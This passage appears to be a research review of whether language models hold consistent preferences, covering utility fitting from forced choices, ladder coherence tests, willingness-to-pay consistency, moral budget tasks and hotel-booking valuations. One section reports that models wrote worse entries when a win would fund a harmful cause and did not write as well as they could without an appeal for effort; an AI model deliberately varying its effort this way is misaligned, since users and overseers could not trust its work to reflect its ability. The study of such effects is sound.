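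A second task showed more clearly that a model can be consistent within each wording but give different answers across wordings. The model played an unemployed worker who received a daily benefit and had to accept or reject permanent job offers. A consistent worker has a minimum acceptable wage, and rejects offers below it and accepts those above. Gemma 3 behaved this way nearly all the time, whether the prompt described a job search, the sale of a good or the sale of a financial asset. The researchers used the minimum to estimate how much the model valued a dollar tomorrow compared with a dollar today, with 1 meaning perfect patience. Describing the task as a job search instead of an asset sale raised the estimate by 0.24 for Gemma 3 and 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1, but lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4.

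These estimates may not measure patience, because the job-search prompt told the model to maximise its lifetime income, so the stated chance of dying was its only reason to prefer money sooner. A model that stops searching too early may have solved a difficult problem badly. The reasoning versions of Phi 4 followed a minimum wage less reliably than the ordinary version, so the advantage that Ge and colleagues found for reasoning models does not extend to every task.

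### Newer and larger models

Bini and colleagues asked whether such effects disappear as models improve. They put 16 questions from psychology experiments to 12 models from four companies, comparing older models with newer ones and small models with large ones. They collected 100 answers per question from each model and classified each answer as rational, typical of people, or neither.

On ten questions about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities, newer and larger models were more often rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, compared with two for its predecessor. On six questions about preferences, newer and larger models were less often rational. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six, and the newer, larger Claude 3 Opus did so on four. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may teach models human preferences, including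 inconsistent ones.

Their definition of a rational answer requires more than consistency. On Kahneman and Tversky's pair of questions, they count a model as rational only if it chooses the sure amount both times. A model that gambled both times would be equally consistent and would fit a risk-seeking utility function, but they classify it as neither rational nor human-like. The questions are also famous, so a newer model may give the typical human answer because that answer appeared in its training data. Ge and colleagues reduced this risk by writing new gambles that resembled the classic ones.

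The prompts placed both questions in one request, with an instruction to treat them as completely separate. Both descriptions were therefore in the model's context when it answered, much as earlier rounds are in a budget dialogue. Asking each question in a fresh conversation might produce more reversals, because the model could not detect that the final amounts match.

The newest models Bini and colleagues tested date from 2024, before reasoning models became common, which may explain why their results look less encouraging than those of Ge and colleagues. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by only about 4% on preference questions and 3% on belief questions. On three of the preference questions, the researchers also added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the model to avoid the mistakes it described. Rational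 answers then fell by about 29%.

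## Small changes to the options and equivalent questions

Besides rewording a choice, a researcher can make one option slightly better or worse, or ask about the same preference through a different kind of question, and check whether the new answers are consistent with the old ones. Two experiments from 2026 did this. The first tested an influential claim from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) that a utility function fits most of a language model's choices, and that the fit improves as models get larger.

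### Utility functions from forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world each model preferred, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They asked about each pair 20 times at a temperature of 1, ten times in each order.

They then fitted a version of Thurstone's random utility model, in which every outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and its own amount of noise $\sigma$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

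$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. There are 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers asked about only some 9,000. They concentrated on outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

To test the fit, Mazeika and colleagues held back some pairs and used the fitted utilities to predict which outcome the model chose more often. In the conference version of the paper, they report 92.0% correct predictions for GPT-4o and 50.3% for a simulated coin flipper. Across models, accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They also report that the chance of an intransitive cycle falls below 1% in the largest models, although their figure for GPT-4o, a log probability of −1.61, is about 2.5%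 if the logarithm is base 10.

Testing a utility function on pairs that weren't used to fit it is a useful safeguard, but the test is fairly easy because the outcomes in most pairs are far apart in value. For example, a model could sort the 500 outcomes into ten equal groups, always rank the groups correctly, and choose arbitrarily between outcomes in the same group. About 90% of random pairs come from different groups, so a utility function would predict around 95% of this model's choices. That is higher than GPT-4o's score, even though this model has no real preferences among similar outcomes.

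The same problem affects the robustness checks in the original version. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, changed the option labels and put long software logs before the question. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities correlated strongly across these variations. Changing the temperature also barely changed the average utilities, with correlations above 0.99. But if the ten-group model completely reshuffled the order within each group whenever the wording changed, its utilities would still correlate at about 0.99 across wordings.

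Some answers depended on which option came first. When they had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, and note that averaging the two orders made the utilities predict choices better. Their interpretation is plausible, but averaging would also hide a failure to compare the options, as it may have done for the Llama base models' choices between gambles.

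### Seven versions of one outcome

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) studied these small differences. They took outcomes from the same collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a ladder of seven with the original. In one ladder, the original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes. The lowest version is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

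Suppose a model prefers ten minutes of ordinary happiness to some other outcome, and prefers intense happiness to ordinary happiness. It should then prefer intense happiness to the other outcome, because otherwise its choices form a cycle.

Ajayi and colleagues compared all seven versions with 30 fixed statements about other matters, again asking 20 times, ten in each order. For each ladder and fixed statement, this produces a curve of seven win rates, which are the shares of replies that chose the ladder version. A coherent model's curve should never fall as the versions improve:

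$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7 .$$

With 100 ladders, each model produced 3,000 curves from about 420,000 replies.

This requirement follows from the triangle inequality, which any mixture of rankings must satisfy. Let $p_{54}$ be the rate at which a model picks version 5 over version 4, and let $p_{4F}$ and $p_{5F}$ be the two versions' win rates against a fixed statement $F$. Then

$$p_{4F} - p_{5F} \le 1 - p_{54} .$$

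If the model always picks the better version in a direct comparison, replacing the worse version with the better one cannot lower the true win rate against the fixed statement. If it picks the better version 97% of the time, the true win rate can fall by at most 3 percentage points. A larger fall in the true win rate would be an inconsistency that random switching between rankings could not explain.

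In direct comparisons, models picked the better version 97.3% of the time, but only 59.5% of the curves never fell. *Incoherent Values?*, a slide presentation from the researchers' laboratory, MINT, gives an example in which the fixed statement was that one alligator is saved from death. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a Chinese open-weight model, became less likely to choose the human's happiness over saving the alligator at two of the six steps up the ladder.

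The table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues ran both with and without reasoning. The last column gives the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Reasoning | Direct answers correct | Ladders with no direct errors | Curves that never fell | Curves with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 95.8% | 24% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
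| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 98.5% | 64% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 98.4% | 56% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 99.2% | 79% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 99.0% | 70% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 99.4% | 85% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 98.8% | 74% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 98.2% | 72% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | Off | 98.6% | 63% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
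| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | On | 97.5% | 49% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Off | 97.7% | 47% | 71.9% | 89.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | On | 94.2% | 20% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

### Single answers and whole curves

The contrast between 97.3% and 59.5% is less dramatic than it looks because the first figure counts single answers, while the second counts whole curves, and a curve fails if it falls at any step. If each of a curve's six steps had an independent 8% chance of falling, about 60% of curves would pass.

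Scoring the direct comparisons in the same all-or-nothing way removes most of the contrast. Models ordered a ladder without direct errors only 54% of the time. This is a rough comparison, because a perfect direct score requires 42 correct answers. Still, among the models in the table, only GPT-5.4 did much better on direct comparisons by this standard (70% against 41% without reasoning, 85% against 59% with reasoning). The 59.5% average also includes a version of GLM-4.5 without chat training, which scored 10.1% and has no direct score. Without that version, the average is 62.8%.

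Some falls may come from flaws in the ladders. To check the ladders, Ajayi and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare the versions in pairs, rank all seven at once, and judge whether each step changed only the intended property. Only nine of the 146 candidate ladders passed the last check on every step. The researchers dropped 22 and kept the 115 inconclusive ones, so at least 91 of the final 100 had a step that did not clearly pass.

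The original happiness statement is also much shorter and vaguer than the six versions around it. One of GLM's two falls in the alligator example came at the step up to this statement, so the change in style could have caused it. If falls are unusually common at that step across all the ladders, style is probably part of the reason.

### Noise, ties and temperature 0

The strict measure is also sensitive to very small differences. If two versions have true win rates of 0.50 and 0.55 and the experimenter collects 20 independent replies for each, the better version will appear to do worse about one time in three. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a coherent curve with win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90. A model with those true rates would fail their test more than half the time.

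More decisive choices would not necessarily help. A model with a 99% chance of choosing each version over the fixed statement would still fail about 69% of the time, because one stray reply in the wrong place lowers the curve from 20 out of 20 to 19 out of 20.

However, Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, where repeated replies to the same prompt nearly always agree. They also say that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. Their results support this, since Claude Opus 4.6 could hardly have passed 80% of its curves if even one reply in a hundred had been a random error. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain the falls that remain in the best models' curves. The noise could matter more for the GPT-5.4 models with reasoning on. At least one GPT-5 model rejects any temperature other than 1, so it is worth confirming that the setting took effect.

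But a temperature of 0 can exaggerate small differences, as it can in budget tasks. If a model's underlying chance of choosing the ladder version falls from 51% to 49% at one step, its win rate drops from 1 to 0. The same setting would hide a larger fall from 90% to 60%, because the model would choose the ladder version every time at either probability. Reading the model's output probabilities, where the provider allows it, would distinguish the two cases.

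Ajayi and colleagues describe two checks for noise. One resamples each curve's replies 2,000 times, and the other counts falls too large for the confidence intervals to explain. Their tables don't include the results of either. At a temperature of 0, both checks would also treat 20 near-identical replies as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

Their less strict measures are more favourable to the models. On average, the closest curve that never changes direction accounts for 93% of the variation in a model's win rates. 77% of curves had a statistically significant upward trend, and knowing a version's place on the ladder helped predict held-back choices for about 95% of ladders. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models respond to the quality of an option but don't reliably put all seven versions in order. That describes the data fairly, but a fall at a near tie is much less serious than a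 fall between two clear preferences, and the published results do not show how many falls were of each kind.

The strict measure can also be too lenient. A model that always chose the fixed statement would have flat curves and a perfect score. With reasoning, at least 22% of Claude Opus 4.6's curves passed without rising significantly. A flat curve may be sensible, because a model can reasonably prefer averting a disaster to any amount of happiness for ten minutes, but it is weak evidence that the model puts the versions in order. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning responded to the ladder much more often but had the lowest score in the table.

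### Reasoning and model size

Turning reasoning on increased the share of never-falling curves by 33 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Nano, 20 for Mini and 17 for the full model. The share rose by only 4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 for Nemotron 3 Super, and it fell by 9 for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Significant rises in the curves became less common in all six models, so some of the improvement may come from flatter curves. Researchers could test this by comparing only the curves in which the model's choice changed at least once.

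Larger models were not consistently more coherent on the strict measure. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and two small models without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral 3B, scored about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence increases with scale. They suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make the small models more coherent.

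But direct comparisons give the opposite ranking within the GPT-5.4 family. Without reasoning, Nano ordered 24% of ladders perfectly, Mini 56% and the full model 70%. With reasoning, the figures were 64%, 79% and 85%. Ministral 3B ordered only 12% perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues also compared a much wider range of models, some with as few as half a billion parameters. So it may be that more capable models rank very different outcomes better, but that size has little effect on consistency between close ones.

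Ajayi and colleagues also found fewer falls on ladders about saving lives and species than on those about religion or personal freedom. They argue that random noise would have spread the falls evenly, and that the models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training text. The evidence for this is weak, because only one ladder was about religion, three were about personal freedom and four were about saving lives and species. Noise also causes more falls wherever the ladder and the fixed statements are close in value, so it could produce different numbers of falls across topics.

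### Two ways to ask what a flight is worth

A second kind of test keeps the option the same and asks about its value in two ways. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) did this with dollar amounts. Software that helps people choose flights or apartments increasingly gives a language model a description of what the user wants, asks it for values, and ranks the options by a utility function fitted to the answers. This method assumes that one utility function can reproduce the answers.

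Ford and colleagues wrote three short user descriptions for each of three kinds of purchase (flights, apartments and hotel rooms). One flight customer, for example, mainly wants a low fare and will accept some inconvenience. The researchers then asked two types of question. In an item question, they described one option without a price and asked for the most the user would pay. In a pair question, they described two offers with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between the offers.

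A model's answers about each flight should be consistent with its answer about the pair. Suppose that, according to a model's answers, the user would pay up to \$400 for flight X and up to \$520 for flight Y, and the airlines charge \$300 and \$350. X is then worth \$100 more than it costs, and Y is worth \$170 more. The user should be indifferent between the flights if Y's price rises by \$70, so the answer to the pair question should be \$70.

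This reasoning assumes that utility is quasi-linear, meaning that the utility of an offer is the item's dollar value minus its price. If the first offer is item $x$ at price $p$ and the second is item $y$ at price $q$, the answer to the pair question should be

$$r = [U(y) - q] - [U(x) - p] .$$

The values $U(x)$ and $U(y)$ can be anything. Ford and colleagues don't assume, for example, that an hour of travel time always has the same value.

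Six models each answered 300 questions 15 separate times in July 2026, giving 27,000 replies in all. Most of the replies were sampled at a temperature of 1.

### One test of all the answers

The global test looks for a single set of item values that explains all the average answers for one model, one kind of purchase and one description of a user. If $\bar Y_c$ is the average answer to question $c$, and $m_c(U)$ is the answer that the values $U$ imply, the test chooses the values that minimise

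$$T = \sqrt{\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{c=1}^{Q} \bigl(\bar Y_c - m_c(U)\bigr)^2 } ,$$

where $Q$ is the number of questions. $T$ is the typical error, in dollars, that remains after the best possible choice of values.

Even a consistent model's answers would contain some error by chance, so Ford and colleagues simulated a consistent model. They shifted each question's replies so that their average matched the best-fitting values. Then, 2,000 times, they drew new samples from the shifted replies, refitted the values and recalculated $T$. If the real $T$ is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, chance is a poor explanation of the error.

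Ford and colleagues ran nine such tests on each model. After correcting for the number of tests, they rejected consistency in all nine for five of the models and in four of the nine for Qwen 3.6 27B. The table gives the typical errors, averaged over the three users for each kind of purchase. Apartment prices are monthly rents, and hotel prices are per night.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
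|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | \$17 (4.6% of price) | \$38 (1.6%) | \$109 (19.9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | \$8 (2.1%) | \$48 (2.0%) | \$104 (18.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | \$15 (4.0%) | \$52 (2.2%) | \$106 (19.2%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | \$11 (3.0%) | \$74 (3.2%) | \$128 (23.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | \$18 (4.9%) | \$142 (6.1%) | \$198 (36.0%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | \$18 (5.0%) | \$65 (2.8%) | \$247 (44.9%) |

Qwen passed the most tests but had the largest errors on hotels and flights. Its replies must have varied a lot, since noisy answers make it harder to rule out chance. As with GARP, a model can pass because the test has little power.

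The hotel errors are not directly comparable with the others. There were only three kinds of room, so the test used three values to explain 23 average answers, compared with 19 values to explain 38 answers for flights. The hotel offers were also more extreme, with the same half-star room appearing at \$100, \$550 and \$1,000 a night.

### Two tests of particular answers

Ford and colleagues used two local tests to find where answers disagreed. The first compares a direct answer with the sum of answers along a path. For example, if offer B could cost \$30 more before the user preferred A, and C could cost \$50 more before the user preferred B, then C should be able to cost \$80 more before the user preferred A. The second compares the answer to a pair question with the difference between two item answers, as in the flight example. In both tests, they rejected consistency if the 95% confidence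 interval for the gap excluded zero.

| Model | Path test: gaps significant | Item test: gaps significant | Item test: preferred offer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 85% | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53% | 77% | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39% | 83% | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40% | 65% | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55% | 88% | 5 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6% | 42% | 1 of 48 |

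A consistent model would have significant gaps about 5% of the time, which is roughly Qwen's rate on the path test. All the other rates are far higher. Disagreement between the two types of question is more common than disagreement between paths, and it is often large. In 37 of the 72 hotel comparisons, even the lower end of the confidence interval for the gap was at least a quarter of the average listed price. The same was true of only nine of the 216 comparisons for flights and apartments.

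The last column counts the comparisons in which the item answers clearly favoured one offer and the pair answer clearly favoured the other. This happened in only 19 of 288 comparisons, but in those cases a shopping assistant would recommend a different offer depending on which question its developer chose to ask.

Ford and colleagues also broke four simple changes, such as a longer flight, into more and more steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap between the direct answer and the sum of the steps rose from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen. Every model had a larger gap with sixteen steps than with two. One possible cause is that models overstate small differences. If a model's answer is \$5 for a change worth \$3, the error is \$2 for one step but \$32 for the sum of sixteen. Four changes are too few to show how the gap usually grows.

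### Why repetition does not close the gaps

Asking a question more often makes its average answer more precise, but the average may settle on a number that doesn't fit the others. Ford and colleagues separate the two kinds of error. In the simplest case, every question has $n$ replies with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the expected squared error is

$$E[T^2] = \frac{Q-r}{Q}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{c=1}^{Q}\delta_c^2 .$$

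Here $r$ is the number of item values the answers can determine, and $\delta_c$ is the gap between the long-run average answer to question $c$ and the answer the best-fitting values imply. The first term is sampling noise and shrinks as $n$ grows, but the second doesn't depend on $n$.

For the flight questions, $Q = 38$ and $r = 19$. If individual replies have a standard deviation of \$30 and the lasting gaps are typically \$15, $T$ is about \$16 with 15 replies per question and still about \$15 with 1,500. Without lasting gaps, the same increase in replies would reduce $T$ from about \$5.50 to about \$0.55.

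Random switching between several sets of preferences can't explain the gaps either. The user descriptions are vague, so a model might answer for a thrifty traveller in one reply and an impatient one in the next. But if every imagined traveller had a quasi-linear utility function, their average would be quasi-linear too, and the average answers would agree. To produce the gaps, the type of question would have to affect which traveller the model answers for, or how it calculates.

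Misunderstanding the question is one possible cause. The pair question asks for a positive number if the second offer could cost more and a negative number if it must cost less. If the right answer is 70 and a model gets the sign wrong in one reply out of five, its average is 42. Collecting more replies would make the average more precise but leave it near 42. Ford and colleagues chose their wording partly to avoid this mistake, and a plot of the individual replies would show it as two clusters with opposite signs.

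The listed prices may also have influenced the values. Item questions show no price, while pair questions show two. A model that values a room more highly when the listing says \$1,000 would therefore give inconsistent answers. Inferring quality from price can be reasonable, but the test treats price only as a cost.

### When a dollar is not always worth a dollar

Quasi-linearity also rules out some consistent people, because it requires a dollar to matter equally however much the person has already spent. Suppose a traveller has \$1,000, and her utility is the quality of the flight plus the square root of the dollars she has left. She would pay at most \$291 for a flight of quality 5 and \$532 for one of quality 10. If the airlines charge \$200 and \$400, her item answers imply, under quasi-linearity, that the second flight could cost \$41 more before she became indifferent between the two.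 Her actual answer to the pair question would be \$58.

She has one utility function, but the test still finds a gap of \$17, or 5.5% of the average price. That is similar to the models' typical errors on flights and larger than most of their errors on apartments. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes effects of wealth and tight budgets. Their results therefore show that no quasi-linear utility function fits the answers, but another kind of utility function might. The finding still matters for software that assumes quasi-linear utility.

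The experimenter could avoid the assumption by asking for the most the user would pay for each of two rooms, then offering both rooms at those prices. At its maximum price, each room is as good as buying nothing, so the user should be indifferent between the two rooms under any utility function. The answer to the pair question should then be zero, and a persistent difference from zero would be much harder to excuse.

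People might fail that test too, since the wording of a question affects what they say they would pay. Ford and colleagues had no human participants and recommend asking people the same questions. That would show whether the models' gaps are larger than those of the users whose preferences the models are supposed to estimate.

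## Whether consistency in one task predicts behaviour in another

Experiments on people give little support to the idea that consistency in one task predicts consistency in another, and the evidence on language models is mixed. Even so, economists often use people's scores on budget tasks as a measure of how well they make decisions in general, and have linked the scores to education, income and wealth. A developer might likewise expect a language model that divides 100 points consistently in an experiment to be just as consistent when it books a hotel room.

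### The same people in an experiment and a supermarket

*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* compares two consistency scores for each of 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The first comes from 22 rounds of a risk task, in which each person chose among 11 ways of dividing 100 tokens between two assets. The second comes from the meat and vegetables the same person bought over 24 months, with each month counted as one choice.

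The average CCEI was almost the same in both settings, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But people who scored higher in one did not tend to score higher in the other. The rank correlation was close to zero. The sample was large enough that a correlation of about 0.06 would have been statistically significant.

The correlation stayed close to zero when the researchers used the Houtman-Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices, adjusted for differences in power between shoppers' budgets, allowed for misperceived prices, and tested stricter theories such as expected utility. They also applied Cherchye and colleagues' permutation test, which rejected random choice at the 5% level for 77% of people in the experiment but 23% in the supermarket. People who passed this test in the experiment were no more likely than the others to pass it in the supermarket (22.5% against 23.1%).

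Scores were more closely related when the tasks looked alike. Another 302 customers completed risk, social and food tasks that all used the same kind of menu. The correlation was 0.41 between risk and social scores, 0.31 between risk and food, and 0.25 between social and food. The researchers suspect that people applied similar rules of thumb to similar screens. For example, 45% of those who chose near-even splits at similar prices in the risk task also did so in the social task, compared with 20% of everyone else. GPT-3.5's nearly identical allocations for gambles, gifts and food could have a similar cause.

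Part of the problem is that the supermarket scores are noisy. Among 938 shoppers with four years of records, scores from two years correlated with scores from the other two at only 0.11 to 0.19. But noise is probably not the whole explanation. If one trait accounted for both the stable part of the supermarket scores and what the risk and social tasks have in common, the correlation between the supermarket and the experiment should have been roughly $\sqrt{0.15 \times 0.41}$, or 0.25, which the study would easily have detected.

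The researchers suggest that consistency is a set of skills rather than a single trait. In their data, people who did better on a short intelligence test made fewer dominated choices in the experiment but were no more consistent in the supermarket. Frequent shoppers were more consistent in the supermarket but not in the experiment.

### Near-perfect budgets and near-random morals

Correlating scores in this way would reveal little about the best language models, because their scores on budget tasks are all close to 1. Giving them a GARP test on a different subject is more informative. Seror (2025) tested 39 models this way with moral questions in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*.

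In each of 160 rounds, the model rated its agreement with five statements from 0 to 5. The statements included that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, and that it is acceptable to risk harming a few people to save many. Seror set something like a budget of 12 units, which every answer had to use exactly. Each point of agreement used one unit, or two for one of the statements. In many rounds, disagreement with some of the statements used units instead. The model picked its answer from a list of 100 allowed combinations.

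On the moral questions, the CCEI ranged from 0.17 to 0.42. Seven models scored higher than at least 95% of simulated random choosers; about two would be expected to do so by chance. GPT-4o scored 0.33, and 30% of random choosers did at least as well. It had averaged 1.000 in Wang and colleagues' risk task. Three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed to beat random choice on the moral questions.

This contrast exaggerates the difference between the tasks, partly because 160 rounds tend to produce a lower CCEI than 25. The lists also made violations hard to avoid. Each list left out about four fifths of the 521 combinations that cost exactly 12 units, yet the test assumes that the model rejected every combination within its budget. Seror acknowledges that a rational model might therefore fail, and so compares each model with random choosers who faced the same lists. Simulating a chooser with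 fixed moral preferences would also help. If that chooser also scored about 0.4, the best models may have been quite consistent.

Passing had no clear connection with a model's general ability. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, passed at the 5% level. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the largest, and 88% of random choosers did at least as well. When Seror let Llama 3.2 1B answer without restrictions, it gave all five statements a 0, the strongest disagreement. But the utility function that best fitted its restricted choices put its ideal answers between 2.2 and 2.8, near the middle of the scale. Seror interprets such estimates as a sign of neutral moral views, although choosing at random from these lists would probably produce similar numbers.

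### Preferences as incentives

A model can also have consistent preferences that affect nothing except its answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities to each model's choices between pairs of outcomes. Each outcome was a political policy or a number of lives saved, either of people of a given religion or nationality or of animals of a given species. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

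They then checked whether a model would do better work for an outcome it had ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcome.

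Zhou and Ackerman also made three other changes to the prompts, to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality at all.

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of low-ranked | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Added appeal to make an effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
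| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A preferred outcome made no detectable difference for any model on any of the four writing tasks. This held even when the gaps in utility were larger and when the models could reason before writing essays. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences measured by this method don't motivate the models, and that apparently misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern.

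The null result is convincing, but it is weaker evidence against a utility function than it first appears. Many of the low-ranked outcomes were still good, such as saving the lives of people of a less favoured nationality. If effort has no downside for a model, a utility maximiser would write as well as it could for any outcome that was better than nothing, and the two entries would be equally good. But the appeal for effort improved the models' writing, so they had not been writing as well as they could.

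The results for harmful outcomes are harder to reconcile with Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion, because the quality of the work dropped when the models were promised one of these outcomes. The researchers chose causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, rather than using each model's own ranking. Adding these causes to the rankings would show whether the fitted utilities could have predicted the drop.

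Zhou and Ackerman also describe an experiment by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. Recommending a donation is closer to the original preference questions than writing a good essay is, because it also involves choosing between outcomes.

### What a model reports and what it decides

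If a utility function guided a model's decisions, one might hope the model could describe it, or adopt a different one when told to. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities on medical diagnosis. The models saw descriptions of patients who might have heart disease or diabetes, of children with a fever, and of crying infants. In one conversation, a model estimated the probability $p$ that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or deferred the decision.

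The researchers assumed that the model attaches a cost to each kind of mistake and to deferring. The expected costs of the three decisions are

$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{FN}, \qquad \text{defer: } c_{\text{defer}},$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 4 and deferring 0.5. The model should then rule out the illness when $p$ is below 12.5%, diagnose it when $p$ is above 50%, and defer in between. Working backwards from many decisions, Yamin and colleagues estimated the costs that best explained each model's behaviour, allowing for some random error. They also asked the models to report their own costs.

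The table shows how often each set of costs implied the decision the model made. For the last column, the researchers added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt and fitted the costs again.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
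| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

All four models described their own decisions poorly, usually by exaggerating how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs over the reported ones, because the researchers appear to have scored the fitted costs on the same decisions they were fitted to. Some fits were also easy because the model nearly always deferred, which a very low cost of deferring explains perfectly.

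The last column shows that the models applied a stable rule almost every time when the prompt included a probability. But the fitted costs also changed, and the models acted as if deferring had a higher cost. The probability was the model's own estimate, so it added no new information about the patient. The fitted costs therefore depended partly on how the prompt presented the case.

When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the fitted costs usually moved in the right direction but often undershot or overshot the target. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 25% with minimal reasoning, and even more often for DeepSeek-R1.

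The researchers also used the fitted costs to predict how much these instructions would improve each model's decisions, judged by the costs they had told it to use. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was 0.56. This is some of the best evidence that a fitted utility function can describe more than the choices it was fitted to, because the prediction used only decisions made before the instructions. A second kind of prediction failed: if the costs were fixed, giving a model more accurate probabilities should have helped most where its own estimates had done the most damage, but the correlation was −0.26. Refitting the costs to the decisions made after each change raised the two correlations to 0.91 and 0.75, but these figures are less impressive because the refitted costs already contain information about the results.

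### Paying for a hotel room

Booking a room is closer to the work that companies want language models to do. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, told three models to act as an assistant that makes all of a user's decisions. In each of 240 choices, the model picked one of two rooms that differed in price and six features. The researchers fitted a utility function to the choices and divided the weight on each feature by the weight on price to get the model's willingness to pay for that feature. They compared these values with Masiero and coauthors' estimates for people choosing rooms at a Hong Kong hotel. The table gives some of the results in Hong Kong dollars per night, for rooms that cost between 1,600 and 3,200.

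| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

The utility functions fitted the choices well, especially Gemini's, and nearly always assigned higher utility to better rooms and lower prices. But the estimated values of room features were unstable. Swapping the order of the two rooms reduced Llama's value for a harbour view from 511 to 193 and raised GPT-4o's from 116 to 365. Some of this may be estimation error, since 240 choices between rooms that differ in several ways provide limited information about any one feature.

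The models also valued features more when the descriptions were longer. Removing a phrase about breakfast and evening cocktails cut the value of club access by about half for all three models. Adding famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view roughly doubled its value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the others. Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this. Part of the effect may be reasonable, because a club with breakfast and cocktails is worth more than a club with no stated benefits. Repeating the same facts at greater length would better test whether length alone matters.

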